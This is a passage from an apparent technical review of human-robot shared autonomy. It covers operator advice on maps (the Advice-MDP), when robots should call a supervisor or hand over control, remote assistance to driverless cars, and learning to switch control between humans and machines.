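Desired and undesired states trade off against each other at a rate that depends on the other available routes. Suppose route A crosses one desired cell and three undesired ones, and route B crosses neither kind. Each route is worse on one count, so both have a total regret of 1, and they would still tie if A crossed thirty undesired cells. Now add route C, which the robot would never use because it crosses thirty undesired cells and no desired ones. C still widens the range for undesired cells to 30, so A's regret falls to 3/30 = 0.1 while B's stays at 1, and the robot takes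 A.

The same arithmetic causes a problem with forbidden states. If the detour closes, the robot can either cross the forbidden bridge or give up and stay at S. Crossing has a regret of 0 for goals and 1 for forbidden states, and giving up has the reverse. The totals tie, so whether the robot completes its mission depends on the desired and undesired marks, even though forbidden states are supposed to be passable when no other route leads to the goal. The paper's text describes a weighted sum in which larger regrets count for more, while its pseudocode adds them without weights. These ties arise either way, so a working system needs an extra rule to break them.

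Vanhée and colleagues report that in their experiments the algorithm always found an optimal policy when the robot could avoid forbidden and undesired states. When the robot could not avoid them, they describe its routes as "very satisfactory" but give no measure.

### The price of speed and strictness

Vanhée and colleagues chose an approximate algorithm because the computation needed to solve problems with several objectives exactly can grow exponentially, and an operator in the field needs a quick answer.

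The approximation comes from storing only one compromise per state. In an ordinary MDP, the best plan from S contains the best plan from every later state, which is why value iteration works. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2011) show in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* that this principle fails for the kind of regret the Advice-MDP borrows. The best compromise for the rest of a trip can depend on how much sand the robot has already crossed, which the state does not record. They solve the problem exactly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, but nobody has shown that this would be fast enough for the robot's map.

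The strict ranking on its own would be less of a problem, since Shakerinava and colleagues find that optimal policies under such rankings keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs. However, it is rigid. Under the Goal Biased MDP, the robot takes the riverside path despite its 1% risk of ending on the forbidden bridge. Under a strict ranking, an expected 0.01 forbidden states is worse than zero, so the robot takes the detour no matter how much sand it has to cross.

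Wray and colleagues let the planner give up a limited amount of a more important objective, called slack, to improve a less important one. In their driving example, the planner can add up to 10 seconds to the expected travel time so that more of the trip is on roads where the car can drive itself. To guarantee a total loss of at most δ, the planner may give up only (1 − γ)δ at each decision, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is a tenth of a second per decision in the driving example. This limit is for the worst case, and they say designers can relax it in practice.

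On road maps of ten American cities, keeping the objectives separate made planning 1.1 to 4.4 times slower than combining them into a weighted sum. The model's ranking of objectives can also depend on the state, so that saving effort comes first when the driver is tired and saving time comes first otherwise.

Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, deal with a side effect of changing rankings, in which a policy planned for highways and another for construction zones can send a robot back and forth between the two areas forever. Their algorithm checks whether the robot can reach the goal from every state and, if not, recomputes the policies, starting with the least important context.

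### A map the operator can draw on

Vanhée and colleagues built their system for the NERVA, a small robot that can survive being thrown over an obstacle and drives at up to 15 kilometres per hour. Their industrial partners already used it for work such as scouting dangerous areas, but only by remote control. They wanted a robot that could find its own way in places where its sensors miss important hazards. A camera may not detect a puddle in a chemical plant, let alone show whether it is deep or corrosive.

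The robot maps its surroundings with a laser, and the map appears on a tablet on the operator's wrist. The operator chooses a kind of advice and draws points, lines or shapes. The software reduces the map of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to a grid of 400 by 400 hexagonal tiles, each about 20 centimetres wide, and treats any tile that contains part of an obstacle as blocked. It then plans a route, smooths it into waypoints and shows it to the operator for approval. In "rush mode", the robot sets off without waiting for approval. The whole cycle takes at most two seconds, so the operator can add a mark during the mission and see the route change.

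### The corridor and the hole

In the corridor test, the robot had to drive to the other side of a building, which it could do without help. In the hole test, it had to avoid a virtual hole in the floor that its model did not contain. Every operator had at least ten minutes of training.

Vanhée and colleagues compared the Advice-MDP with an MDP without advice, teleoperation, plan revision and action pruning. In plan revision, the operator accepts or rejects each proposed route. When rejecting a route, the operator marks where it goes wrong, and the planner removes that one state and tries again. In action pruning, a learning method, the operator checks the robot's actions one by one during training.

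| Method | Corridor: mission time | Corridor: operator time | Hole: mission time | Hole: operator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-MDP | 33.7 s | 0 s | 43.4 s | 8.1 s |
| Teleoperation | 22.3 s | 22.3 s | 27.2 s | 27.2 s |
| MDP without advice | 34.5 s | 0 s | robot falls | 0 s |
| Plan revision | 35.0 s | 1.7 s | 75.2 s | 34.9 s |
| Action pruning (operator time is for training) | 269.9 s | 348.8 s | 316.7 s | 472.7 s |

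In the hole test, advice took 70% less of the operator's time than driving did, but the mission took 60% longer. The robot drove more slowly than a person would have and stopped to turn at waypoints. For a single trip, advice saves 19.1 seconds of the operator's time and adds 16.2 seconds to the mission, so it is worth giving if a second of the operator's time matters at least 0.85 times as much as a second of delay. An operator with one robot and an urgent task might reasonably prefer to drive.

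The paper also reports that the mission was 81.3% autonomous with advice. That figure is the share of the 43.4 seconds in which the operator was not busy, so it adds no evidence.

Plan revision did worse than teleoperation on both measures, partly because operators could remove only one tile at a time. Operators using the Advice-MDP could cover the whole hole with a few strokes. A hole one metre wide would span about five tiles, and the next route could pass right beside the tile just removed. If operators could reject a whole area at once, much of the gap might disappear. The results therefore combine the effects of advising in advance and having a better drawing tool.

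The ranking itself got little testing. In the hole test, the operator marked tiles only as forbidden and the robot had a way around them, so an ordinary MDP with a large penalty on those tiles would also have found a safe route. Neither test made the robot choose between a forbidden state and a long stretch of undesired ones, where the Advice-MDP should differ from a method that uses a single scale.

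Other details limit how far the times generalise. The planner assumed that every move succeeds, so the trials did not involve the uncertainty that MDPs are designed for. The text gives 20 repetitions of each experiment, but the results caption gives 12. The paper reports only averages, with no measure of variation between trials. The difference between 8.1 and 27.2 seconds is large enough that it probably reflects a real saving on this task, but the 0.8-second difference between the Advice-MDP and the MDP without advice in the corridor means very little.

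### Advice that outlasts the mission

A mark belongs to a place rather than a route, so the planner can reuse it for any start and goal, whereas plan revision needs a new check for every plan. An operator with a few free minutes after arriving can mark the hazards before anyone has set a destination. For ten trips past the hole, the advice would still take 8.1 seconds in total, while driving would take about 272 seconds at the speed measured in the test.

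Mistakes last just as long, so the robot in the bridge example now loses 2 points to a false warning, or 40 to a missing one, on every trip. A correct warning also becomes false when the snow melts, and a robot that stays off the bridge is unlikely to find out. Vanhée and colleagues acknowledge that operators may have to keep watching the area and updating their advice, which uses some of the time that marking in advance was supposed to save.

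Bignold, Cruz and colleagues make the same distinction for learning agents in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Bad advice does no lasting harm if the agent uses it for a single step, but it becomes a major problem if the agent keeps it and applies it to similar states. They mention a method that gradually forgets old advice unless a person renews it. This method suits advice about snow better than advice about a hole, because the hole is just as dangerous after the robot forgets it.

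People can also give stricter advice than they would want after seeing its consequences. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to draw traffic rules for robots carrying materials around a factory, including one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The software then showed them pairs of routes, some of which broke a rule to save time, and learned from their choices how much time saved would justify breaking each rule. Nearly everyone accepted some violations. After at most 20 choices, the revised rules improved the robots' performance by 14% on average, and the gains were largest for people whose original rules had slowed the robots most.

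These people were willing to make trade-offs that a strict ranking doesn't allow, although the method assumes that rules such as safety regulations stay mandatory. An operator could give an Advice-MDP some of the same flexibility by marking such an area as undesired instead of forbidden, but would first need to know how much time the ban adds. The tablet shows the route the robot will take, and a second route planned without the ban would show the difference.

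### Other forms of advice

Marking places is only one way to advise an agent. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, ask which forms of advice are natural for a person to give and how much an agent needs. They address naturalness by argument, and their experiments use a simulated user. Their agent knows how the world works but not exactly what the user wants, which is the opposite of the problem facing the robot at the snowy bridge.

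The simplest form of advice they discuss is "here, you should have done that". They consider it natural because the user only has to know a better action, not the best one or any reward values. They also propose a form in which the user names an action and the outcome it is meant to achieve. Suppose a driver tells a navigation system to take road Y, hoping to see a canyon. Given only the action, the system might take Y and switch back to the shorter road X as soon as possible. If it is also told about the canyon, it can stay on Y until the canyon and then switch to X.

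To interpret this advice, the agent assumes that the named outcome s′ has the highest value of

T(s, a, s′) V(s′) + (1 − T(s, a, s′)) V_min

where V_min is the lowest value of any state. In a lottery with a 1/4 chance of winning 100, a 1/2 chance of winning 10 and a minimum of 0, the scores are 25 and 5, so the player is hoping for the 100. If the larger prize were only 15, its score would be 3.75 and the player would be hoping for the 10. The named outcome therefore tells the agent something about the user's values that the action alone does not.

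In 50 simulations on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, naming outcomes was much more useful than naming actions alone when the user gave all the advice at once. Fewer than ten pieces of advice, given one at a time in response to each new policy, worked better than an average of 17 pieces of action advice given together. But on small grids, which are closest to a robot's map, naming the outcome added essentially nothing, since "go north" already implies the cell to the north.

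Unlike people, simulated users never get confused or answer late. Bignold and colleagues tested 20 students with no experience of machine learning, who helped an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. Ten recommended the next action, and ten judged the last one as good or bad. The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate and gave advice on more than twice as many steps, although all 20 had heard the best strategy beforehand. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) tested a method for teaching agents by spoken instruction. People found it less frustrating than an earlier method, Policy Shaping, and gave about the same amount of input with both.

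Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains much of the difference in accuracy. The car usually has to keep accelerating in one direction for a while, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is still correct. A late judgement can be applied to a different action from the one the student meant. The recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes and a late recommendation is wrong. A mark on a map avoids this problem if the operator draws it before the robot sets off.

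## Deciding when to call the supervisor and hand over control

An operator can mark a map at a convenient time, but a call for help during a task interrupts whatever they are doing. They also need time to look around before they start driving a robot. The agent therefore has to decide whether a call is worth the interruption and how early to make it.

### Rules that use the agent's own values

The simplest rules use the Q-values the agent has already computed. The agent can ask for help when its best action has a low value, which means the task is going badly; when its two best actions have nearly the same value, which means the choice is unclear; or when its best and worst actions have very different values, which means a mistake would have serious consequences.

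At S in the bridge example, the robot's model gives the bridge 96 points and the detour 94. If the model included the snow, the bridge would be worth 54. The thresholds below are invented.

| Rule | Robot's model | Model that includes the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if the best value is below 80 | 96, no request | 94, no request |
| Ask if the two best values are within 5 points | 2 apart, request | 40 apart, no request |
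| Ask if the best and worst values are over 20 points apart | 2 apart, no request | 40 apart, request |

The robot's model is the same on snowy mornings as on dry ones, so each rule gives the same result on both. Under the second rule, the robot does ask the supervisor, who might then mention the snow. But it asks on every trip, because the detour is short enough to keep the gap between the two routes small. If the detour were ten steps longer, the gap in the robot's model would be 12 points and the robot would cross in the snow without asking.

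The third rule works better when the person or agent giving the advice applies it. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents have a limited budget for advising one another. In one version, an adviser that is familiar with the other agent's situation gives advice only if its own best and worst Q-values there are far enough apart. A supervisor who knows about the snow would see a gap of 40 points at S and give advice.

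Another approach is to monitor the agent's progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares a learned policy with simpler rules, one of which raises an alert when a robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds. *UniIntervene* (2026) also waits for progress to stall for a sustained period, which it detects from a learned estimate of the value of continuing. Such rules can react to snow that is missing from the model, but only after the robot is stuck.

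A second rule in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* lets the robot ask for help only if it is predicted to make little progress alone and to reach a good outcome with help. If a human would do no better from the robot's current state, the robot should not call one, however low that state's value is.

### What an answer is worth

The robot has a reason to ask about snow only if its model includes the possibility of snow. If the model assigns snow a probability p, the bridge is worth 96 − 42p on average, and the detour is still worth 94. If the robot asks first and gets a correct answer, it takes the bridge on dry days and the detour on snowy ones, for an average of 96 − 2p. The value of the answer is 96 − 2p minus the larger of 96 − 42p and 94, the values of the two routes without asking.

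| Probability of snow | Best route without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Bridge | 0 |
| 1% | Bridge | 0.4 |
| 4.8% | Either | 1.9 |
| 10% | Detour | 1.8 |
| 50% | Detour | 1.0 |

The answer is never worth more than 1.9 points, because a robot that suspects snow loses little by taking the detour. The answer's value also doesn't rise and fall with the robot's uncertainty, which is greatest at 50%. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. An agent can be very unsure what reward it will get even when the same action is best under every plausible model, and then no answer can improve its decision. Novelty is also an unreliable sign that the agent needs help, since an unfamiliar state may have one obviously good action while a familiar state may still require a hard choice.

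Uncertainty and novelty can still be useful when the agent is trying to learn. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) describes methods based on them as generally better than asking at random when the learner can ask only a fixed number of questions. These methods also don't require anyone to estimate what each possible answer would change.

The supervisor can also give wrong answers. If the chance of snow is 10% and the supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, the value of asking falls from 1.8 points to about 1.5. At an error rate of 31%, asking is no better than always taking the detour.

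All these calculations treat a request as a single event, but in a long task, one request affects whether the next is needed. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) tested a rule that called for help whenever the estimated chance of eventual success fell below a threshold. The helper improved the situation slightly, but once the agent took over again, the estimate soon fell back below the threshold. This repeated switching kept the agent in poor states, and the results were worse than when help came at random moments. A planner can avoid this by accounting for what happens after each handover.

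### The Mixed MDP

The Mixed MDP of Mouaddib and colleagues computes in advance who should control the robot, what they should do and when the robot should ask for attention. It combines the robot's and the human's MDPs and adds the human's level of attention. Each state is a pair (s, i), where s is the ordinary state and i is the attention level, from 0 to n. For example, a level could mean that the person checks on the robot once every five minutes.

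Each action is also a pair, (x, y), where x is an action by the robot or the human and y concerns the human's attention. While the robot is in control, it can request one level more, one level less or no change. The human can take control only at level n, and attention rises by at most one level per step, so a handover to the human takes time. A handover to the robot can happen immediately, and the human's attention can then drop to any lower level at once.

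The reward is the task reward minus a cost for the action and the attention:

R((s, i), (x, y)) = R(s) − Cost(x, y, i)

A separate function, Tₗ(i′, i, y), gives the probability that attention moves from level i to level i′ after request y. It allows for a person who refuses a request or is too busy to respond. If the change in attention doesn't depend on how the robot moves, the Bellman equation is:

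V(s, i) = max [R(s) − Cost(x, y, i) + Σ T(s, x, s′) Tₗ(i′, i, y) V(s′, i′)]

The maximum is over all permitted pairs (x, y), and the sum runs over all next states s′ and levels i′. T contains the robot's success rates when x is a robot action and the human's when x is a human action. The result is still an ordinary MDP, so value iteration can solve it.

Suppose the levels are 0, 1 and 2, the detour is closed and the robot's model includes the snow. The robot starts at P, the cell before S, which is two steps from the bridge cell. Every step subtracts 1 point, including a step spent waiting, and the supervisor accepts every request.

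| First request | Sequence of states | Value before attention costs |
|---|---|---|
| At P | (P, 0), (S, 1), (bridge, 2), human drives | 93.5 |
| At S | (P, 0), (S, 0), (bridge, 1), (bridge, 2), human drives | 92.5 |
| On the bridge | (P, 0), (S, 0), (bridge, 0), (bridge, 1), (bridge, 2), human drives | 91.5 |
| Never | (P, 0), (S, 0), (bridge, 0), robot crosses alone | 53 |

If the robot asks at once, the supervisor is ready just as the robot reaches the bridge, whereas if it asks only on arrival, it has to wait there for two steps. Asking early takes no more of the supervisor's time, because each of the three plans with help has one step at level 1 followed by the drive.

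A rule that calls the supervisor when the robot's value falls below a threshold would mistime the call. The robot's value without help is 55 on the bridge, 54 at S and 51 at the depot, three cells before S. A threshold of 60 would trigger a call at the depot, and the supervisor would reach full attention two steps too early.

If the supervisor accepts each request with probability 0.8, the best time to ask can change. If the robot starts asking at P, it now waits on the bridge for half a step on average. Starting one cell earlier cuts the average wait to 0.14 steps, but the supervisor is then ready a step too soon in 64% of cases. The earlier start is better only if the penalty for a step of full attention is less than about 0.56 points.

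Mouaddib and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot on a 7 × 7 grid that must take pictures in three places. Some cells are hard for it to cross alone, and it can request attention over Wi-Fi. The state must record which pictures remain, so 49 cells give up to 392 states, and three levels of attention would raise that to 1,176. They also report a successful trial with a Koala robot, which drove itself in open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones. They give no performance figures for either example, so the paper doesn't show how much operator time the plans saved.

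The policy covers every combination of state and attention, so the robot can carry on if the supervisor does something the plan didn't recommend or hands back control early. But the robot can plan only for difficulties in its model, so if the model leaves out snow, the robot never calls for a driver to deal with it.

The planner also needs the human's success rates. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that these may be unknown or change over time, which is a reason to learn from experience when to switch control.

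### Operators who differ and change

A single attention level leaves out much that affects whether a person can help. Fu and Topcu replace it with a separate MDP for the operator's cognitive state. Requests from the robot, work the operator takes on, and other outside events can change this state. The operator can take control only in certain cognitive states. The Mixed MDP's attention levels are a special case of this model. Fu and Topcu assume the operator model is given and suggest estimating it from data. The model may be hard to keep current because, as Zilberstein points out, people get better with practice and take longer to switch tasks when tired.

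Operators also differ in skill. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a robot with two possible destinations. One is worth 100 points but can be reached only by crossing ice, and the other is worth 10 points and can be reached over normal ground. An expert can drive the robot over the ice, but an apprentice would probably send it into the water, which is prohibited. Each operator is on duty half the time.

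A planner that models every operator as the same average person estimates a success rate of about 50% on ice, so it always takes the safe route for 10 points. If the planner is told who is on duty, it crosses the ice with the expert and takes the safe route with the apprentice, averaging 55 points before costs.

Mahmud and colleagues use the same example to show why a planner should choose the driver and the route together. An earlier model by Costen and colleagues (2022) starts with a fixed policy for each controller and then chooses among the controllers. Under its own policy, the robot heads for the safe destination, so the expert has to take over at the start to reach the better destination. With a joint plan, the robot drives itself to the edge of the ice and calls the expert only there.

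In Costen and colleagues' model, the robot never observes an operator's state directly and has to infer it, a difficulty that this example leaves out. Mahmud and colleagues instead assume that the system can observe whether each person is busy, tired or poorly connected. A control room can log who is busy, but tiredness is harder to measure.

In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues collected data on how people respond to a robot's requests for help. In a virtual office, 140 people did computer maintenance tasks while a lost mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it to the right room in 29.3% of cases, said they couldn't help in 21.3% and ignored it in 45.3%.

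Their fitted model gives the probability of help as 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where:

f = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ

Here h is the person's underlying helpfulness, b is how busy they are and ρ is how often the robot has recently asked them. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ come from the data. Because ρ appears only multiplied by b, frequent requests make a busy person less likely to help but don't affect someone with free time.

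The robot can't observe h, so its planner keeps a probability distribution over h and updates that distribution after each response. It may ask a stranger partly to find out whether that person is helpful. In a second study, this robot did 1.5 times as well as robots whose models lacked either the personal factor or the situational ones, while making about a sixth fewer requests.

These people were bystanders with their own work to do, so a paid supervisor would presumably respond more often. But if a supervisor accepted only 29.3% of requests, raising attention by two levels in the Mixed MDP would take almost seven requests on average instead of two, so the robot would need to start asking much further from the bridge.

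When several robots share one operator, helping one can delay help for the others. The operator should usually go first to the robot that gains most from help, which may not be the one with the lowest value. Suppose one robot's value is 54 points alone and 94.5 with the operator, while another's is 20 alone and 25 with the operator. Helping the robot with the lower value gains only 5 points, while helping the first gains 40.5. If each step of waiting loses 1 point, the first robot should still wait for an operator who will be free in ten steps. The HHP-MDP assigns requests among several people, and Costen and colleagues (2024) studied how several robots can share a single operator whose state is uncertain.

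### Engagement as part of the plan

A request can also affect how the person responds later. The Mixed MDP doesn't represent this, because its attention transition depends only on the current attention level and the current request. In the model, a supervisor whom the robot has called ten times for nothing is as likely to respond as one at the same attention level whom it has never called.

Suppose a robot will cross two snowy bridges. A driver adds half a point at the first, where the detour is open, and 40.5 points at the second, which has no detour. If a call at the first bridge reduces the chance of a response at the second from 90% to 80%, the robot gains half a point at the first but loses about 4 points on average at the second. The planner can account for this only if the state includes the supervisor's engagement.

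Shekhar and colleagues' 2026 framework adds an "interaction context" to the task state. This context records who holds the initiative, how the other party may respond, and whether the task is going normally or the system is recovering from a problem. As a person's engagement declines, the system may delay an action, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, depending on how each choice would affect later cooperation. The group's 2021 model of support requests included the probability that support is available, but not the effect of the robot's behaviour on the person's engagement.

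The framework doesn't model what the human believes or intends. Shekhar and colleagues say that this keeps it tractable, and that their experiments produced richer policies than existing models allow. Their published extended abstract leaves the formal model, proofs and experiments to a longer version, so readers can't use it to check how large the state space becomes or how a designer would measure engagement. Nanavati and colleagues' results do support the premise that earlier requests affect later help, at least when people are busy.

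### When nobody answers

Zilberstein requires more than a good average result. Even when people respond late or make mistakes, a strong semi-autonomous system must stay in a live state, meaning one from which it can still reach its goal with human help. A weak system also plans for human help but can't guarantee that it will stay in a live state.

The guarantee holds only for a given model of human behaviour, which assumes that someone will eventually respond. To meet the guarantee, the system must be able to wait safely, and it must override human actions that would lead to a dead end. For example, when the Mars rover Curiosity detects an irregularity, it enters a safe mode and keeps itself in working order until engineers send a new plan. However, Zilberstein doesn't count it as a strong system because its own planning leaves out human actions.

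Timing matters more for a car. Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who don't look across a curve 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 140 to 220 metres in that time, so a handover that begins at the curve is too late, even if the driver takes the wheel at once.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe plan for the possibility that a person asked for a decision may not respond. They criticise earlier systems for making a one-shot choice, in which the agent either decides alone or hands the decision to a person and waits. If the person never replies, the agent may miss a joint activity with others who depend on it.

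They replace the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, A means that the agent tries to decide, H that it hands the decision to a human, and D that it changes arrangements with other people to gain time. In the strategy ADH, an agent that can't decide in time postpones a meeting and then asks its user. A single longer postponement can be better than the strategy ADHADH, which disturbs everyone twice.

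The best strategy depends on what the robot can infer from the supervisor's silence. Suppose the robot is at S with the detour closed, and there is a 50% chance that the supervisor is away. If present, the supervisor has a 50% chance of replying at each step. Having the supervisor drive would add 40 points after subtracting the penalty for using their attention, and each step of waiting loses 1 point. After four silent steps, the chance that the supervisor is there has fallen to 1 in 17, so the expected gain from waiting one more step is 40 × 0.5 / 17, or about 1.2 points. After five silent steps, the expected gain is only 0.6 points, less than the 1 point lost by waiting, so the robot should cross alone.

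A strong system might wait longer. If getting stuck is a dead end, the robot can't accept a 30% chance of it just because the average result is better. It has to stay at S for as long as that is safe, even after several unanswered calls.

Scerri and colleagues used MDPs to choose strategies for transferring control in Electric Elves, a system that ran for more than six months at the University of Southern California. Its software agents rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found presenters for a group of researchers. The agents made thousands of decisions about when to consult people, which Scerri's team describes as consistently sensible, and they often transferred control several times when someone didn't respond.

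In separate experiments, the agents consulted people most when the penalty for changing arrangements was moderate, and acted more on their own when it was very low or very high. Lowering the penalty for delays therefore doesn't always lead an agent to ask more often.

### Remote assistance to driverless cars

Companies with driverless cars face the same decisions on public roads. California's new rules, approved in April 2026 and summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), define two kinds of remote worker. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and can also give it a new goal. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

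The difference is who does the driving after the human gives input. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a remote worker can propose a path, but the car still does the driving and may stop instead. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant gave it directions to move to the kerb. The car did the driving itself.

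A borderline case appears in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), which reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said it had used this only in training.

Delay matters much more when a remote person drives the car than when they answer its question. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. A remote driver would face this delay twice, once for the video to arrive and again for the command to reach the car. At 35 miles per hour, the car would travel about 5 metres in that time with a driver in the US and 8 with one abroad, not counting the driver's reaction time. A stopped car can wait for an answer, as long as the answer is still correct when it arrives.

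Waymo's published figures also give an upper limit on the attention its cars receive from remote staff. About 70 staff on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 hours a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of more than 400,000 weekly rides. The actual time could be much lower, because those hours include time when staff are idle or doing other work. California now requires companies to explain what triggers a request and how quickly staff respond. Companies must include these details in the safety case, which is their argument that their cars are acceptably safe. Under the California DMV's rules, they must also report the average and maximum communication delay.

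The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a remote assistant gave a car a wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

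The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this as a finding of the NTSB's investigation, but the NTSB published it in March 2026 as preliminary information and had not yet determined the probable cause. The account establishes the order of events, but not why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

In this case the car stopped and asked at the right moment, and the error came afterwards. All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a car that asks because it can't tell what it is seeing has little basis for rejecting the answer. The car could ask a second person before driving on. If each assistant wrongly gave the all-clear once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. Two people looking at the same unclear video would probably make the same mistake more often than that.

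Asking for help doesn't prevent mistakes that the car makes without being in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a software fault that could make Waymo cars stopped for a school bus drive on before its signals ended. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by December 2025, so the wrong answer in Austin came after that repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. A car that wrongly concludes it may drive on has no more reason to call for help than the robot at the snowy bridge. Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars continuously, so they may not see the mistake in time to correct it.

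## Learning who should act when the agent's policy is fixed or still improving

A planner such as the Mixed MDP needs estimates of how well the robot and the driver each cross a snowy bridge before it can decide which of them should do it. Without these estimates, a system can try both and learn a switching policy from the results. This policy gives control to the human or the machine in each state, and the machine's own policy can stay unchanged.

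### Choosing the controller before the action

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, describe this as an MDP with two layers. In the first layer, the switching policy looks at the state s and at who had control a step ago, and picks the next controller, d. In the second, that controller takes an action a from its own policy, and the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The switching policy tries to minimise the sum, over all steps, of

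c′(s, a) + c_c(d) + c_x(d, d_prev)

Here c′ is the cost of the action itself, such as hitting an obstacle, c_c is the cost of having d in control for one step, and c_x is the cost of changing from the previous controller, d_prev, to d.

Suppose a human driver has just taken the robot over one snowy bridge and there is another ahead. The robot drives as well as the human on the dry ground between them. If the penalty is 1 point for each step of human control and 3 points for each switch, handing control back and taking it again loses 6 points. The driver should keep control if the bridges are fewer than six steps apart.

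In this model, an action has the same effect whoever takes it, and the controllers differ only in which actions they choose. Every crossing therefore provides data on the effects of steering on snow, whoever is driving. A standard learning algorithm would merge the two layers, the driver's choice of action and the action's effect, and record only that choosing a certain driver at S led to a certain next state. That record is of little use when the driver changes. An algorithm that keeps the layers separate has to learn the new driver's habits but can reuse what it learned about the bridge.

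### What the learner guarantees

Before each episode, the algorithm of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues uses past data to compute a range of plausible values for every unknown probability, then plans as if the most favourable values were true. This optimism makes a rarely tried driver seem good, so the algorithm tries it. If the results are poor, the range narrows and the algorithm stops choosing that driver.

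Regret is the total extra cost compared with the best switching policy, which someone could compute only if they knew all the probabilities. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret stays below a limit that grows roughly as

L√(|S||A||D|T) + L|S|√(|A|T)

where L is the number of steps in an episode, T is the total number of steps, and |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and controllers. A hundred times as many steps raises this limit only about tenfold, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

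For a single team, the guarantee is slightly weaker than UCRL2's, a standard algorithm that ignores the two layers. With the experiment's 3 actions, 2 controllers and roughly 1,875 states, the limit is about 26% higher than UCRL2's, leaving out constants and logarithms. The method has an advantage when several teams work in similar environments and share what they learn about those environments. For ten teams, its limit is about 43% of UCRL2's.

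The proof assumes a finite number of states, known costs, and controllers whose behaviour isn't affected by switching. The last assumption often fails for people, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee covers only the total, so serious failures can still occur while the algorithm is learning.

The experiment used a simulated car on a three-lane road, with a penalty of 10 points for driving into another car, 4 for a stone and 2 for grass. The machine had learned to drive on roads without other cars. The "human" was a formula that chose lanes using noisy estimates of these penalties, which made it better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse on quiet roads. The algorithm learned to use the machine on quiet roads and switch to the human as traffic increased. It did about as well as UCRL2 over 20,000 episodes with one team, and much better than UCRL2 with ten teams that had different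 simulated drivers. The simulated drivers never got worse after a switch, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the main assumption fails.

### Training the machine for the states it will get

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the machine's policy together with a triage policy, which decides whether the human or the machine acts. The best triage policy depends on what the machine does well, and the machine should practise the situations that triage will assign to it. For example, if a machine will drive only on quiet roads, practising in heavy traffic may waste its capacity.

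Training has two stages. The first uses recordings of the human driving alone, which avoids putting an untrained machine on the road. The method weights each recorded step by how likely the machine would be to take the same action, relative to the human. If the human chose an action 10% of the time and the machine would choose it 50% of the time, the step counts five times as much. This works only if the human takes each action the machine might need at least occasionally, because an action that never appears in the recordings can't be reweighted.

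In the second stage, the human and the machine drive together. The triage policy usually gives control to whichever has the lower estimated cost, but sometimes picks the other to keep learning. The method updates the machine's policy only on steps where the machine was in control.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on a similar simulated road. In one scenario, the human overlooked other cars and the machine overlooked grass, and the trained pair did better than either alone. In another, the machine could see everything, but its control carried an extra penalty to represent a human who prefers to drive. The machine had control about 25% of the time, compared with about 45% in the first scenario.

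The most informative comparison was between joint training and a setup in which the machine first learned to drive alone, and its policy was then frozen while the triage policy kept learning. They performed about equally well in these two scenarios. Joint training had a clear advantage only in a third scenario, where the human overlooked cars when taking over. In one example, the triage policy switched control from the frozen machine to the human because of a stone ahead, and the human then missed a car. The jointly trained machine kept control at that point.

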